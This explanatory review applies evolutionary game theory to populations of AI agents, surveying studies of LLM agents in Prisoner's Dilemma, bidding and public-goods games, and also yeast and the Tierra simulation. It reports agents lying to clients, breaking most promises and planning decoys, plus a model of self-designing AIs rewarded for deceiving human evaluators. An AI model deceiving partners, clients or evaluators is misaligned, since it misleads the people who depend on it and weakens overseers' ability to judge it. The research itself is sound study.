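The deceptive agents did not clearly outscore their opponents in either game. A second model, GPT-4o, classified the programs and found that deceptive agents tried to exploit weaknesses most often and were the only ones to use feints regularly. Some of these feints may have been ineffective. One deceptive agent planned to use a decoy function and misleading comments to hide a search through its opponent's possible replies. Its finished program contained the search but neither the decoy nor the comments, which the instructions for writing code had forbidden.

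### Two stable outcomes

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then put the average payoffs for each pairing into the replicator equation. In the Coin Game, plain maximisers displaced both other types. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one were each stable.

They attribute the cooperative agents' success in the Prisoner's Dilemma to programs similar to *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates on the first move and then repeats its partner's last move. A simple calculation shows how such programs can create two stable outcomes. These are the total payoffs over ten moves if the only alternative is to defect every time:

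| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 |
| Agent always defects | 14 | 10 |

If a share x of the population plays tit-for-tat:

tit-for-tat's payoff = 30x + 9(1 − x)

defector's payoff = 14x + 10(1 − x)

These are equal when 16x = 1 − x, so x is 1/17, or about 6%. Tit-for-tat spreads if it starts above that share and disappears if it starts below. In games of 50 moves, the length used for the replicator result, the threshold is 1/97. Kimi-K2's programs were more complicated than these, so the real threshold could be very different.

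This is positive frequency dependence, as in the naming game. It can preserve differences between populations, but not a mix of honest and deceptive agents within one population. Two marketplaces running the same copies under the same rules could become one honest and one deceptive, depending on which agents happened to arrive first. An operator would need to push the honest share past the threshold only once, whereas in the example of cheats and checkers, cheating can return whenever inspections stop.

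Cooperation failed in the Coin Game, where a program has to work out where the coins and the opponent are before it can reciprocate. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that it failed because rules for reciprocating are harder to write as programs in that game. Permission to deceive also gave no advantage over simply maximising payoffs. Both results rest on average payoffs, with no estimate of how often another sample of games would have produced different stable populations.

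### Deceivers that earn less than the other types

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, did make such an estimate. They gave copies of Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model, one of three personas. Neutral agents had no extra instruction. Benevolent agents were instructed to care about the opponent's payoff as much as their own and to have no wish to deceive, but to defend their score. Deceptive agents were instructed to care more about their own payoff and were allowed to consider misleading the opponent. Each pairing played 30 games of 30 moves, 15 with messages between the agents and 15 without. The software reversed one action in ten at random, so an agent could not be sure whether a defection was intended.

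The researchers report these average payoffs per move in the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral agent earns | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| Deceptive agent earns | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| Benevolent agent earns | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

The paper does not label the matrix as coming from the games with or without messages, but its other results show that it describes the games with messages. In the matrix, benevolent agents earn the most against every opponent, so only an all-benevolent population is stable. Tirapongprasert and colleagues recalculated the outcome 2,000 times from resampled games. With messages, the all-benevolent population was stable in 70% of the resamples and deceivers died out. Without messages, the all-neutral population was stable in 86%, whereas in the matrix a lone benevolent agent can invade that population.

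Deceivers earn less than neutral agents against all three opponents, by 0.64, 0.10 and 0.21. Under the replicator equation, the ratio of deceivers to neutral agents changes at a rate equal to the difference in their payoffs:

rate of change of log(deceivers/neutral agents) = deceivers' payoff − neutral agents' payoff

The right-hand side is at most −0.10 whatever the mixture, so the ratio halves at least every seven units of time. Deceivers therefore disappear, even if they start as the great majority, unless users keep adding new ones. In a benevolent population, a rare deceiver earns 1.63 while the others earn 1.90, a difference of 0.27. If new deceivers equal to 1% of the population arrive per unit of time, their share settles at about 0.01/0.27, or 3.7%. The same balance between supply and selection kept some robots lighting up near the food.

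A deceiver outscores a neutral partner by 1.69 to 1.55, but a neutral agent in the deceiver's place would have earned 2.33. A developer who compared the two types by head-to-head results would therefore keep the deceivers, even though they earn less on average.

Messages hurt the deceivers because they helped honest agents recover from accidents. Without messages, two neutral agents could misread a reversed action as hostility and retaliate against each other for the rest of the game. When agents could send messages, the chance that a neutral agent returned to cooperation after mutual defection rose from 9% to 22%. Neutral agents broke 1.1% of their promises to cooperate and benevolent ones broke none, so partners had reason to believe them. Deceptive agents broke 84%, and their messages gave almost no information about their next move.

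Without messages, the all-deceptive population was stable in 26% of the resamples. Honest and deceptive populations could then both be stable in some resamples, which is closer to Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's result.

The winning persona, benevolent, was less cooperative than its name suggests. When benevolent and neutral agents played each other, the benevolent agents earned 2.34 points per move and the neutral agents 1.84. A lone defector gains 5 points while its partner gets nothing, so the benevolent agents must have defected on about 10% more of the moves. An all-benevolent population also earns less than an all-neutral one, 1.90 against 2.33. Selection would therefore remove deception but leave the population worse off than if every agent had stayed neutral. However, the benevolent agents' lead in a neutral population is only 0.01 (2.34 against 2.33), too small to be sure of.

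The deceptive agents' written reasoning did not reveal which promises they meant to break. But Tirapongprasert and colleagues also trained a classifier on the model's internal activations, and it perfectly separated deliberate betrayals from defections caused by the random reversals. The classifier may still be a poor test for lying, because the researchers recorded the activations at the point where the agent stated its action. It may have detected only whether the agent was about to write "Cooperate" or "Defect". The sample also contained only 25 accidental betrayals.

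### Lies without an instruction

In both experiments, agents became deceptive mainly because a prompt allowed it. An operator could remove that kind of deception by finding and deleting the prompt. Deception that arises from the task is harder to remove because the prompt contains no instruction to deceive.

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied six models in 50 bidding scenarios. Two agents compete for a contract, each with a private profile of its true skills, costs and delivery time. A client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the bidders say and picks one. An auditor, also GPT-4o, compares their statements with the private profiles and counts the false claims. In one scenario, the client wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needs 21 days and the other needs at least $6,500, so neither can honestly claim to meet the client's terms.

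The researchers then let one agent revise its strategy. It took part in a bidding session, learned the outcome, reflected on why it had won or lost and rewrote its own instructions. These are the results before and after for agents whose prompts did not mention deception:

| Model | Bids won | Sessions with a lie | Lies per session | Turns with a lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 3.62 → 3.74 | 52% → 68% |
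| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 3.02 → 3.42 | 40% → 60% |
| Kimi-K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 3.54 → 3.78 | 44% → 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 3.46 → 3.92 | 64% → 78% |
| Grok-4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 3.26 → 3.64 | 36% → 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 3.06 → 3.54 | 54% → 70% |

All six models won more often and lied more after the revision. The pattern was similar when they had explicit permission to deceive. Qwen, for example, went from winning 12% of bids to winning 56%, and from lying in 70% of its turns to lying in 82%.

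The rise in wins is doubtful, however, because the "before" figures are identical to those from an earlier test in which each bidder made a single pitch. In that test, the two bidders' win rates added up to only 4–12% when the prompts did not mention deception, even though the client was told to name a winner. In the tests with several turns of debate, the rates added up to 100%. The increase may therefore come largely from a change in how the researchers ran or scored the sessions. Even after the revision, every model in the table won fewer than half its bids.

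The "before" figures for turns with a lie are also inconsistent with the paper's definitions. A single pitch has only one turn, so the share of turns with a lie should equal the share of sessions with a lie, but for Qwen they are 52% and 88%. The number of lies per session is a safer measure, and on average it rose only from 3.3 to 3.7.

Most of the lying was there from the start, so the experiment is better evidence that the task produces deception than that self-revision does. The debates give a rough idea of how much permission to deceive adds. Across seven pairings, the first bidder told about 3.2 lies per session without permission, roughly three quarters of the 4.2 it told with permission.

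It is less clear whether the lies helped. When both bidders had permission to lie, the one that won more often told at least as many lies as its rival in all seven pairings, but the difference was never more than half a lie per session. Gemini won every session in a set of ten scenarios after its prompt advised it to be honest and warned that lying would ruin its reputation. The auditor still counted more than five lies per session, so these wins can't be credited to honesty.

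When the agents reflected without guidance, Gemini chose deception 80% of the time and Qwen 60%. Strategies that the researchers had steered towards deception won every time for both models when transferred from one scenario to nine others, while Qwen's honesty-guided strategy won two thirds of the time.

Ying and colleagues' experiment did not test their claim that deception is evolutionarily stable. Each agent revised its strategy once, and honest and deceptive agents did not compete in a population over generations. To show stability, the researchers would have had to introduce a few honest agents into a deceptive population and find that honesty could not spread.

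### What the victim can do

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a deceived partner sees the defection and can defect on the next move, in which case the deceiver loses the gains from future cooperation. In the bidding task, the client never discovers whether the winner could deliver, and no bidder carries a damaged reputation into later bids. The bidders also have no joint gain to protect, because only one of the two can win the contract, even if both are honest.

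A second game played by the same Gemma agents supports this explanation. Four agents shared a resource that some of them had to maintain, and those who did the work could not exclude free-riders. When the agents could exchange messages, a lone deceiver among three benevolent agents earned 7.13 per round, while the others earned 1.38 each. Without messages, the deceiver earned 3.76 and the others earned 2.14 each. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the benevolent agents could not withhold cooperation from the deceiver alone, and its false promises to help kept them working for its benefit.

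A developer can therefore learn little from a test in one game about which prompts will spread in another. A deceptive prompt might fail in repeated dealings between suppliers and still do well in one-off sales to strangers. If customers eventually compared promises with deliveries, those sales would become more like repeated dealings.

### When evaluators reward deception

Developers and users also choose which AI systems to keep, and a system can deceive them too. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models programs that design their own successors. People control the computing power that each program's successors receive, and this determines the program's fitness. In one version of the model, fitness is the sum of two parts:

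fitness = reward for real capability + reward for deceiving evaluators

Harris makes three main assumptions. Fitness has an upper limit. Successors inherit capability and deceptiveness independently, so a more deceptive program is neither better nor worse at designing capable successors. Every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which from then on produces only copies of itself. Without locked copies, fitness might not rise, because a good program could design a worse successor and its own design would be lost.

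With these assumptions, Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest value that the programs can reach. If capability can add up to 10 and deception up to 4, that value is 14, which a population can reach only by maximising both. A locked line with full capability but a deception reward of only 1 has a fitness of 11. The best locked line grows 14/11 times as fast per generation, so after ten generations its size relative to the more honest line has increased by a factor of about 11.

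Unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma, this model has only one outcome, because the programs do not interact. Deception brings the same reward whether one program deceives or all of them do. If evaluators became more suspicious as deception spread, the reward would shrink and the result could change.

It also matters whether capability and deception are independent. Suppose each program can divide ten units of effort between them, and each unit spent on capability adds 1 to its fitness. The fittest program spends all ten units on capability if a unit spent on deception adds 0.5, and all ten on deception if it adds 1.5.

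Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as automated scores on well-defined tasks, instead of human judgment. This would remove the reward for deceiving human evaluators, but programs could still find ways to score well without being useful, as Volkswagen's engine software did on an automated test. The corresponding change in the bidding task would be to pay bidders according to what they deliver.

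### Whether copies cooperate because they reason alike

All the agents in the Kimi-K2 and Gemma experiments ran on a single model, so one could object that they should cooperate. If copies reason alike, each should expect the others to decide as it does, and mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection. This reasoning, which Douglas Hofstadter called *superrationality*, is controversial. According to causal decision theory, an agent should ignore the correlation, because its choice does not cause its partner's and defection gives it a better outcome whatever the partner does. According to evidential decision theory, the agent should treat its own choice as evidence about what its partner will do.

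For an agent that accepts the evidential view, the strength of the correlation matters. Suppose it believes that its partner will make the same choice with probability p and the opposite choice otherwise. With the usual payoffs:

expected payoff from cooperating = 3p

expected payoff from defecting = p + 5(1 − p)

Cooperation is better when p is above 5/7, or about 71%. Some of the models that Kundu and colleagues tested with similarity scores reasoned this way. More often, the models assumed that a partner that did not match them would defect. Under that assumption, defecting always earns 1, so cooperation is better when p is above one third.

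Even among copies with identical weights, p can be below 1. If three quarters of the copies have instructions to deceive and always defect, an honest copy that cooperates will meet another cooperator only a quarter of the time. Its p is then 25%, below the one third needed for cooperating to earn as much as defecting when the other partners always defect. Cooperating earns 0.75 on average, while defecting earns 1. The agents in the Kimi-K2 and Gemma experiments were not told in their prompts that their opponents ran on the same model, so those games hardly tested the objection.

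Telling agents how similar they are might help, but only if the information is reliable and the agents use it sensibly. Kundu and colleagues found that Gemini and Claude responded even to similarity scores that were random noise. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated when they were told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Models that compared their reasoning with another model's also consistently rated the two as very similar. A deceptive agent could exploit these tendencies by claiming to be a copy.

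*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) analyses what a trustworthy score could achieve. In its main example, two agents each get a payoff of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and its partner gets 0. Each agent cooperates if the difference it observes between itself and its partner is at or below its threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two agents' thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1.

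If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate and earn 3 points. If one agent lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect more often, the gap between them becomes 0.1. That agent then cooperates when the error is at most 0.8, or 80% of the time, and its partner cooperates when the error is at most 0.9, or 90% of the time. An agent gives its partner 3 points by cooperating and gets 1 point itself by defecting, so the first agent now earns 3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.9. It earns less because lowering its threshold also made it less similar to its partner, which now cooperates less often.

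Mutual defection is also stable. If both agents have thresholds of zero or less, they defect even against exact copies, and if only one raises its threshold, it gains nothing. When Oesterheld and colleagues trained neural networks from random starting points to respond to each other, the networks generally ended up defecting. Networks that had first learned to cooperate with copies of themselves reached partial cooperation. Similar agents can therefore cooperate but don't always do so, and the starting point again affects the outcome.

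Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tried this idea with programs written by a different model, DeepSeek-V3. They told two agents to write programs that cooperated if the opponent's code looked similar, even if it was not identical. Over ten runs of a 20-move Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs cooperated on 85.5% of moves. After a move on which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

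The similarity check may not have caused this cooperation, because the instructions also suggested cooperating at first and falling back on tit-for-tat if the code analysis was inconclusive. Two tit-for-tat programs would have cooperated throughout without comparing any code. The experiment also had no deceptive agents. One suggested check counted how often the words for cooperating and defecting appeared in the opponent's code, and a deceptive program could pass it by choosing its words carefully.

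## A uniform population that splits into contributors and free-riders

Most of the experiments with honest and deceptive agents gave the agents different prompts from the start. Free-riders can also develop when every agent starts with the same instruction and that instruction changes only in small steps. Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback (2004), in *The evolutionary origin of cooperators and defectors*, showed that selection can bring such a population to a moderate level of contribution and then split it into agents that contribute a lot and agents that contribute very little.

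### The continuous snowdrift game

The snowdrift game is named after two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would prefer the other to do the shovelling, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck. With only two actions, it has the same structure as the Hawk-Dove game. Doebeli and colleagues let each agent choose how much to contribute. An agent that contributes x while its partner contributes y earns:

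payoff = B(x + y) − C(x)

Both agents receive the full benefit B, which depends on their total contribution, but each bears only its own cost C. For example, two AI agents might use the same database, and x could be the fraction of its computing budget that each agent spends correcting the database's errors.

An agent gains from its own corrections, whereas in a Prisoner's Dilemma help benefits only the partner. *Evolutionary Dynamics*, a review by Hauert, illustrates the game with baboons that groom each other. A baboon that grooms less saves effort and loses nothing as long as its partner doesn't respond, so contributions in the Prisoner's Dilemma fall to zero.

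Now suppose that everyone contributes x and one agent switches to a slightly different amount, y. Its partners all still contribute x, so its advantage over the others is:

advantage = [B(x + y) − C(y)] − [B(2x) − C(x)]

If contributing slightly more brings an advantage, the new type spreads and replaces the old one. The population then moves upwards in small steps and stays more or less uniform. It stops at a contribution x* where a little more would bring exactly as much benefit as it costs:

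B′(2x*) = C′(x*)

Here B′ and C′ are the slopes of the two curves, meaning the extra benefit and the extra cost per extra unit contributed.

Selection draws the population towards x* if contributing more pays below x* but not above it. The difference B′(2x) − C′(x) must therefore fall as x rises:

2B″(2x*) − C″(x*) < 0

B″ and C″ are the rates at which the slopes of B and C change. The factor of 2 appears because the total in each pair rises by two units when every agent raises its contribution by one.

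Once the population has reached x*, a single agent that contributes one unit more raises the total by only one unit, so the 2 disappears. The population splits if:

B″(2x*) − C″(x*) > 0

In that case x* is the worst contribution an agent can make there, and both slightly more and slightly less earn more. Biologists call the resulting split *evolutionary branching*. If the expression is negative, x* is the best contribution and the population stays there. (Hauert's general formula for this last test has a stray factor of 2, but his version for quadratic curves is correct.)

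### A worked example

Take one of Hauert's examples, in which contributions lie between 0 and 1:

B(z) = 6z − 1.4z², so B′(z) = 6 − 2.8z

C(x) = 4.56x − 1.6x², so C′(x) = 4.56 − 3.2x

The net gain from contributing slightly more is then:

B′(2x) − C′(x) = (6 − 5.6x) − (4.56 − 3.2x) = 1.44 − 2.4x

This is zero at x = 0.6, positive below it and negative above it, so selection moves the population to 0.6, where each agent earns B(1.2) − C(0.6) = 5.184 − 2.16 = 3.024.

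The test for a split gives −2.8 + 3.2 = 0.4, which is positive. An agent that contributes y when all the others contribute 0.6 has an advantage of 0.2(y − 0.6)². This advantage is 0.002 if it contributes 0.5 or 0.7, 0.032 if it contributes 1, and 0.072 if it contributes nothing.

The population splits because each further unit of contribution takes less effort than the one before, and the effort per unit falls faster than the benefit per unit. In the database example, an agent might use much of its budget just to learn how the database is organised, so it makes more sense to correct many errors or none than to correct only a few.

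When partners contribute different amounts, with an average of m, the part of an agent's payoff that depends on its own contribution y is:

(1.44 − 2.8m)y + 0.2y²

The squared term is positive for every m, so the best contribution is always 0 or 1. The two groups therefore move apart until they reach those limits. With other curves they may stop earlier. In one example from EvoLudo, Hauert's collection of online simulations, the contributors settle below the maximum.

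At the limits, B(2) is 6.4, B(1) is 4.6 and C(1) is 2.96, which gives these payoffs:

| | Partner contributes 1 | Partner contributes 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent contributes 1 | 3.44 | 1.64 |
| Agent contributes 0 | 4.60 | 0 |

If q is the share of contributors:

contributor's payoff = 3.44q + 1.64(1 − q) = 1.64 + 1.8q

free-rider's payoff = 4.6q

The two payoffs are equal when 2.8q = 1.64, so q is 0.586. The population ends up with about 59% full contributors and 41% free-riders. Both types earn 4.6 × 0.586 = 2.69, so the free-riders earn less than the 3.02 they earned when everyone contributed.

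The average contribution has fallen only slightly, from 0.6 to 0.586. Payoffs fall mainly because the contributions are now uneven. In 17% of pairs, both agents are free-riders and get nothing. In another 34%, both contribute, but the second unit adds only 1.8 to each agent's benefit, compared with 4.6 for the first. Hauert calls this the Tragedy of the Commune and warns that such unequal contributions can cause conflict among people because they violate accepted ideas of fairness.

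Even before the split, the population earned less than it could have. If every agent contributed 0.93, each would earn 3.46, but selection would pull contributions back down to 0.6.

In the final mix, an agent that always contributes 0.586 earns about 0.05 less than the specialists, which always contribute everything or always contribute nothing, so selection removes it. Selection doesn't remove an agent that randomises, contributing everything with probability 0.586 and otherwise nothing, because it earns the same as the specialists, as in the Hawk-Dove game.

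Branching theory does not determine whether specialists or randomisers will prevail. Nunn and colleagues point out that it cannot handle the ordinary Hawk-Dove game. An agent's payoff in that game is linear in its probability of playing Hawk, so the test for a split gives exactly zero.

The first steps of a split also bring little gain. An increase of 0.002 on a payoff of 3.024 is less than 0.1%, so luck could easily outweigh it in a small population. But a user who rewrites a prompt can take a much larger step. An agent told to contribute nothing immediately gains 36 times as much as one told to contribute 0.5.

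### When no split occurs

Hauert also simulated games in which the population did not split:

| Benefit B(z) | Cost C(x) | Net gain from contributing slightly more | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7z − 1.5z² | 8x − x² | −1 − 4x | Everyone contributes 0 |
| 7z − 1.5z² | 4.6x − x² | 2.4 − 4x | Everyone contributes 0.6 |
| 7z − 1.5z² | 2x − x² | 5 − 4x | Everyone contributes 1 |
| 3.4z − 0.5z² | 4x − 1.5x² | −0.6 + x | 0 if the population starts below 0.6, 1 if it starts above |

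The first three games differ only in the cost of contributing. Lowering that cost raises everyone's contribution but never splits the population, because the test for a split gives −3 + 2 = −1 each time. In the earlier example, a subsidy that lowers the cost of every unit equally would therefore prevent a split only if it were large enough to make everyone contribute fully.

In the second game, free-riders can survive only if agents have no moderate option. If agents must contribute either 0 or 1, the population settles at 63% contributors and 37% free-riders, who all earn 3.48. If they can also contribute amounts in between, moderate contributors earn more than either group. Both groups then shift toward moderate contributions until everyone contributes 0.6 and earns 3.84. An operator who offers only "contribute" and "don't contribute" may therefore preserve free-riding that allowing amounts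 in between would remove. *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game* (2015) analyses when gradual change leaves one type and when it leaves two.

The outcome of a game can depend on how much the population contributes at the start. In one EvoLudo example, a population that starts with low contributions splits into contributors and free-riders, while one that starts with high contributions ends up with everyone contributing the maximum.

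Selection can also maintain a wide range of types instead of two. *Feisty fish and birds with attitude* (Eigentler, 2024) describes a simulation in which the most competitive animals got the best resources but had less left over for reproduction. When good resources were rare, competitiveness often varied widely, though all the animals were equally successful at reproducing. In other conditions, the whole population grew more competitive until the animals had so little left for reproduction that weak competitors took over, and the cycle began again.

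### Larger groups

In a group of n agents, the benefit depends on the total of n contributions, so the population stops where B′(nx*) = C′(x*). With the curves from the worked example:

x* = 1.44/(2.8n − 3.2)

This is 0.6 for pairs but only 0.18 for groups of four. The test for a split is the same as before, so the population still splits. A full contributor and a free-rider earn the same when the other members are expected to contribute 0.586 between them, whatever the size of the group. The share of full contributors is therefore:

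q = 0.586/(n − 1)

In groups of four, only about 20% of agents contribute, and the average payoff is 2.37 instead of 2.69. In groups of ten, 6.5% contribute. (The benefit curve turns down above a total of 2.14, but these groups rarely contribute that much.)

Larger groups can also eliminate contributions. In the last game in the table, pairs can reach full contribution if they start above 0.6. In groups of three, the net gain from contributing slightly more is always −0.6, so everyone ends up contributing nothing.

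These calculations assume groups of a fixed size. Brännström and Gross (2010), in *Consequences of fluctuating group size for the evolution of cooperation*, found that fluctuations in size make a split less likely when an agent's payoff is a benefit minus a cost. Large enough fluctuations can keep the population uniform at a point where it would otherwise split.

### Yeast that live on other cells' sugar

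Baker's yeast prefers simple sugars such as glucose, but it can live on sucrose (table sugar) by making invertase, an enzyme that breaks sucrose into simple sugars near the cell wall. According to *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, the cell that makes the enzyme captures only about 1% of these simple sugars, and the other 99% drift away to other cells.

In 2009, Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden grew normal yeast with a strain they had engineered to make no invertase. These free-riders saved the energy and materials needed to make the enzyme. In most cases the mixture settled at a balance in which both strains survived. *Games microbes play*, a 2010 conference abstract on the work, explains that each strain did better than the other when it was rare.

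The 1% that producers keep can explain why. Suppose a cell's growth is the square root of the sugar it gets. Every cell gets S units of shared sugar, and a producer gets 1 unit more but loses 0.1 in growth by making the enzyme:

producer's growth = √(S + 1) − 0.1

free-rider's growth = √S

When producers are very rare, S is close to zero, so a producer grows at 0.9 and a free-rider hardly grows at all. When producers are common and S is 100, a producer grows at 9.95 and a free-rider at 10. The two grow equally fast when S is about 24.5. (These numbers are invented, but the experimenters also explained the coexistence by benefits that do not rise in proportion to the sugar.)

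*Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory* argues that calling the enzyme "cooperation" led researchers to expect free-riders to win. It notes that producers grown alone on sucrose do much better than free-riders grown alone, so the two strains were unequal even without their effects on each other. This is a good reason to use the word carefully, but it does not make the snowdrift game a bad model, because that game also assumes that contributors benefit from their own contributions. *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation* reports that producers spread when they keep more of the sugar for themselves.

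The yeast experiment shows that contributors and free-riders can coexist, but it doesn't show that a uniform population splits into them, because the researchers created the free-riders. Natural free-riders may be rare. *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast* (Bozdag and Greig, 2014) reports that all 110 wild strains examined made invertase.

Free-riders do not always lower the total benefit, although they do in the worked example. MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, found that a yeast population can do best when it contains both contributors and free-riders.

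### Copying between neighbours

In the models so far, agents meet at random. Hauert simulated an all-or-nothing snowdrift game on a grid, where each agent played its four neighbours and sometimes copied one that earned more. Each agent got a benefit b if at least one of the pair contributed. A lone contributor paid the full cost c, and two contributors paid half each. With random meetings, the share of contributors would be:

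1 − c/(2b − c)

Contributors usually did worse on the grid than they would have with random meetings. They died out on the grid when c was more than about 81% of b, a level at which random meetings would have kept them at about 32% of the population.

This is because an agent in this game does best by doing the opposite of its neighbours. Contributors therefore form thin, branching lines instead of solid blocks, which brings them into contact with many free-riders. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, a grid helps contributors. They disappear when agents meet at random, but on a grid they form compact clusters and survive if the benefit is more than about 14 times the cost.

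The grid's effect also depends on how agents copy each other. When Hauert removed agents at random and let their neighbours compete to fill the gaps, the grid did almost no harm to cooperation in the snowdrift game. The yeast results conflict with the theory more directly, since *Games microbes play* reports that spatial structure always helped the producers. Normal yeast makes less invertase when glucose is plentiful, whereas Hauert's agents could not adjust their contributions. It isn't clear whether this difference explains the conflict.

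*Evolutionary dynamics of continuous public goods games in structured populations* (2025) extends the analysis to groups of neighbours that can contribute any amount. It finds that the outcome depends on whether the benefit rises linearly, levels off or follows an S-shaped curve.

### Programs that ran their neighbours' code

Free-riders that nobody designed can also evolve among computer programs. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Ray started it with a single program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself. Random errors changed some of the copies. When the memory was nearly full, the system removed programs, usually the oldest or those that had made the most errors.

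A program in Tierra could not overwrite another program, but it could run the other's code, which made free-riding possible. A free-rider could arise from a single changed bit. The ancestor calculated its own length by finding the markers at its beginning and end, and the changed bit could make a marker in the middle look like the end marker. The program then measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those, leaving out the part that did the copying.

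Its offspring could not reproduce alone, but if a complete program lay close enough in memory, they could find and run that program's copying code. Ray called these short programs parasites. They typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run, or well under an hour on his laptop.

The parasites did their hosts no direct harm but competed with them for space, and their small size gave them an advantage when the system favoured small programs. As hosts became scarce, however, many parasites could no longer find copying code nearby. They made errors and died, and the hosts recovered. When Ray turned mutation off, the two types continued to rise and fall in cycles, so the parasites did not depend on a supply of new errors to survive. (The robots that kept revealing the food did depend on one.)

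The parasites also helped other types survive. Ray started one run with complete programs of 20 sizes, and after 30 million instructions only the eight smallest were left. When he added a parasite to the same mix, 16 sizes, including the parasite, remained after 35 million instructions.

In Tierra, selection acted on program code. Copies of an AI agent share the same code, so the closest counterpart would be a change in a prompt or memory file. For example, an agent might drop its instructions for checking facts because it can read the results other agents have saved. It could become a free-rider in one step, unlike the population in the snowdrift game, but it would still depend on the others to do the checking.

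Some of Ray's programs evolved defences against parasites. Some, 79 instructions long, resisted the 45-instruction parasite until a 51-instruction parasite got around their defence. Others, which Ray called hyper-parasites, exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying code, that code replaced the parasite's record of its own position and length with the hyper-parasite's. From then on, the parasite used its processing time to copy the hyper-parasite, and the parasites died out.

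Free-riding later returned. The surviving programs were closely related, and some evolved into a shorter form of 61 instructions. These could reproduce only next to similar programs, because they relied on their neighbours to pass them control of the processor. Programs of 27 instructions then evolved that sat between these neighbours, took control as it passed, and used it to copy themselves.

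## AI assistants whose users copy what succeeds

The free-riders in Tierra spread because their offspring inherited their code, but an AI assistant's instructions can spread when a user whose assistant does badly copies the settings of someone whose assistant does better. A 2026 experiment simulated 512 such users, who could switch between three models and between selfish and collective instructions. When their assistants played in groups of 64, at least 80% of users ended up with selfish instructions. In groups of four, the result depended much more on the game.

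### Strategies written in advance

The experiment built on *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, in which Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe complete strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in words. GPT-4o then turned each description into a Python program. Such programs can play huge numbers of games with little computing power, and people can inspect them before using them.

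In the larger experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote strategies and coded them. The prompt specified a collective or selfish attitude, or a synonym such as "benevolent" or "opportunistic". It also included an instruction to expect independent strategies from other AI systems, so the models had no reason to expect to meet copies of themselves.

The strategies played three repeated games. In the public-goods game, agents decide whether to contribute to a shared pool, as in the earlier example of free-riding. In the collective-risk game, the group risks a disaster unless enough agents contribute. In the common-pool game, agents draw on a shared stock that runs down if they take too much. After each round, agents saw how many others had cooperated but not which ones.

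A typical selfish strategy by GPT for the public-goods game starts by defecting and cooperates only after at least half of the other agents have cooperated two rounds in a row. If fewer than half of them cooperate for two consecutive rounds, it defects for the rest of the game. When every agent in a group uses this strategy, none ever cooperates, because each waits for the others to start. GPT's typical collective strategy starts by cooperating and continues as long as at least half of the group cooperated in the previous round.

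### The imitation rule

After playing in random groups, users compare their payoffs with those of others and may copy a peer's model and attitude:

chance of copying = 1/(1 + e^(−β × (peer's payoff − own payoff)))

This is the Fermi rule, which *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* borrowed from statistical physics. The parameter β is the strength of selection. If β is zero, users copy half the time whatever the payoffs. If β is large, they almost always copy peers who earn more and almost never copy those who earn less. When the peer earns one unit more, the chance of copying is 56% for a β of 0.25, 73% for a β of 1 and 98% for a β of 4. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) points out that doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the payoffs.

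Some users also change their model or attitude at random. This mutation keeps the population from staying uniform for long. In an earlier version of the experiment, with a different imitation rule, the 64 most successful users kept their settings, the other 448 copied someone, and each copy had a 10% chance of mutating. About 45 users therefore mutated in every generation, even if one type had displaced all the others. Each type's share of the population stays near a balance between mutation and selection, like the one that kept a few robots revealing the food.

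### Groups of 4 and groups of 64

These are the average percentages of each type when β was 1 and each user played 16 games per generation. Results with four games per generation hardly differed. Welfare runs from 0 for the worst possible outcome to 100 for the best.

| | Public goods, 4 | Collective risk, 4 | Common pool, 4 | Public goods, 64 | Collective risk, 64 | Common pool, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
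| Claude, collective | 12 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Claude, selfish | 26 | 37 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| Gemini, collective | 19 | 4 | 42 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini, selfish | 26 | 11 | 42 | 17 | 7 | 13 |
| GPT, collective | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT, selfish | 8 | 33 | 2 | 66 | 79 | 31 |
| All selfish types | 60 | 81 | 46 | 90 | 91 | 80 |
| Welfare | 63 | 57 | 90 | 4 | 23 | 14 |

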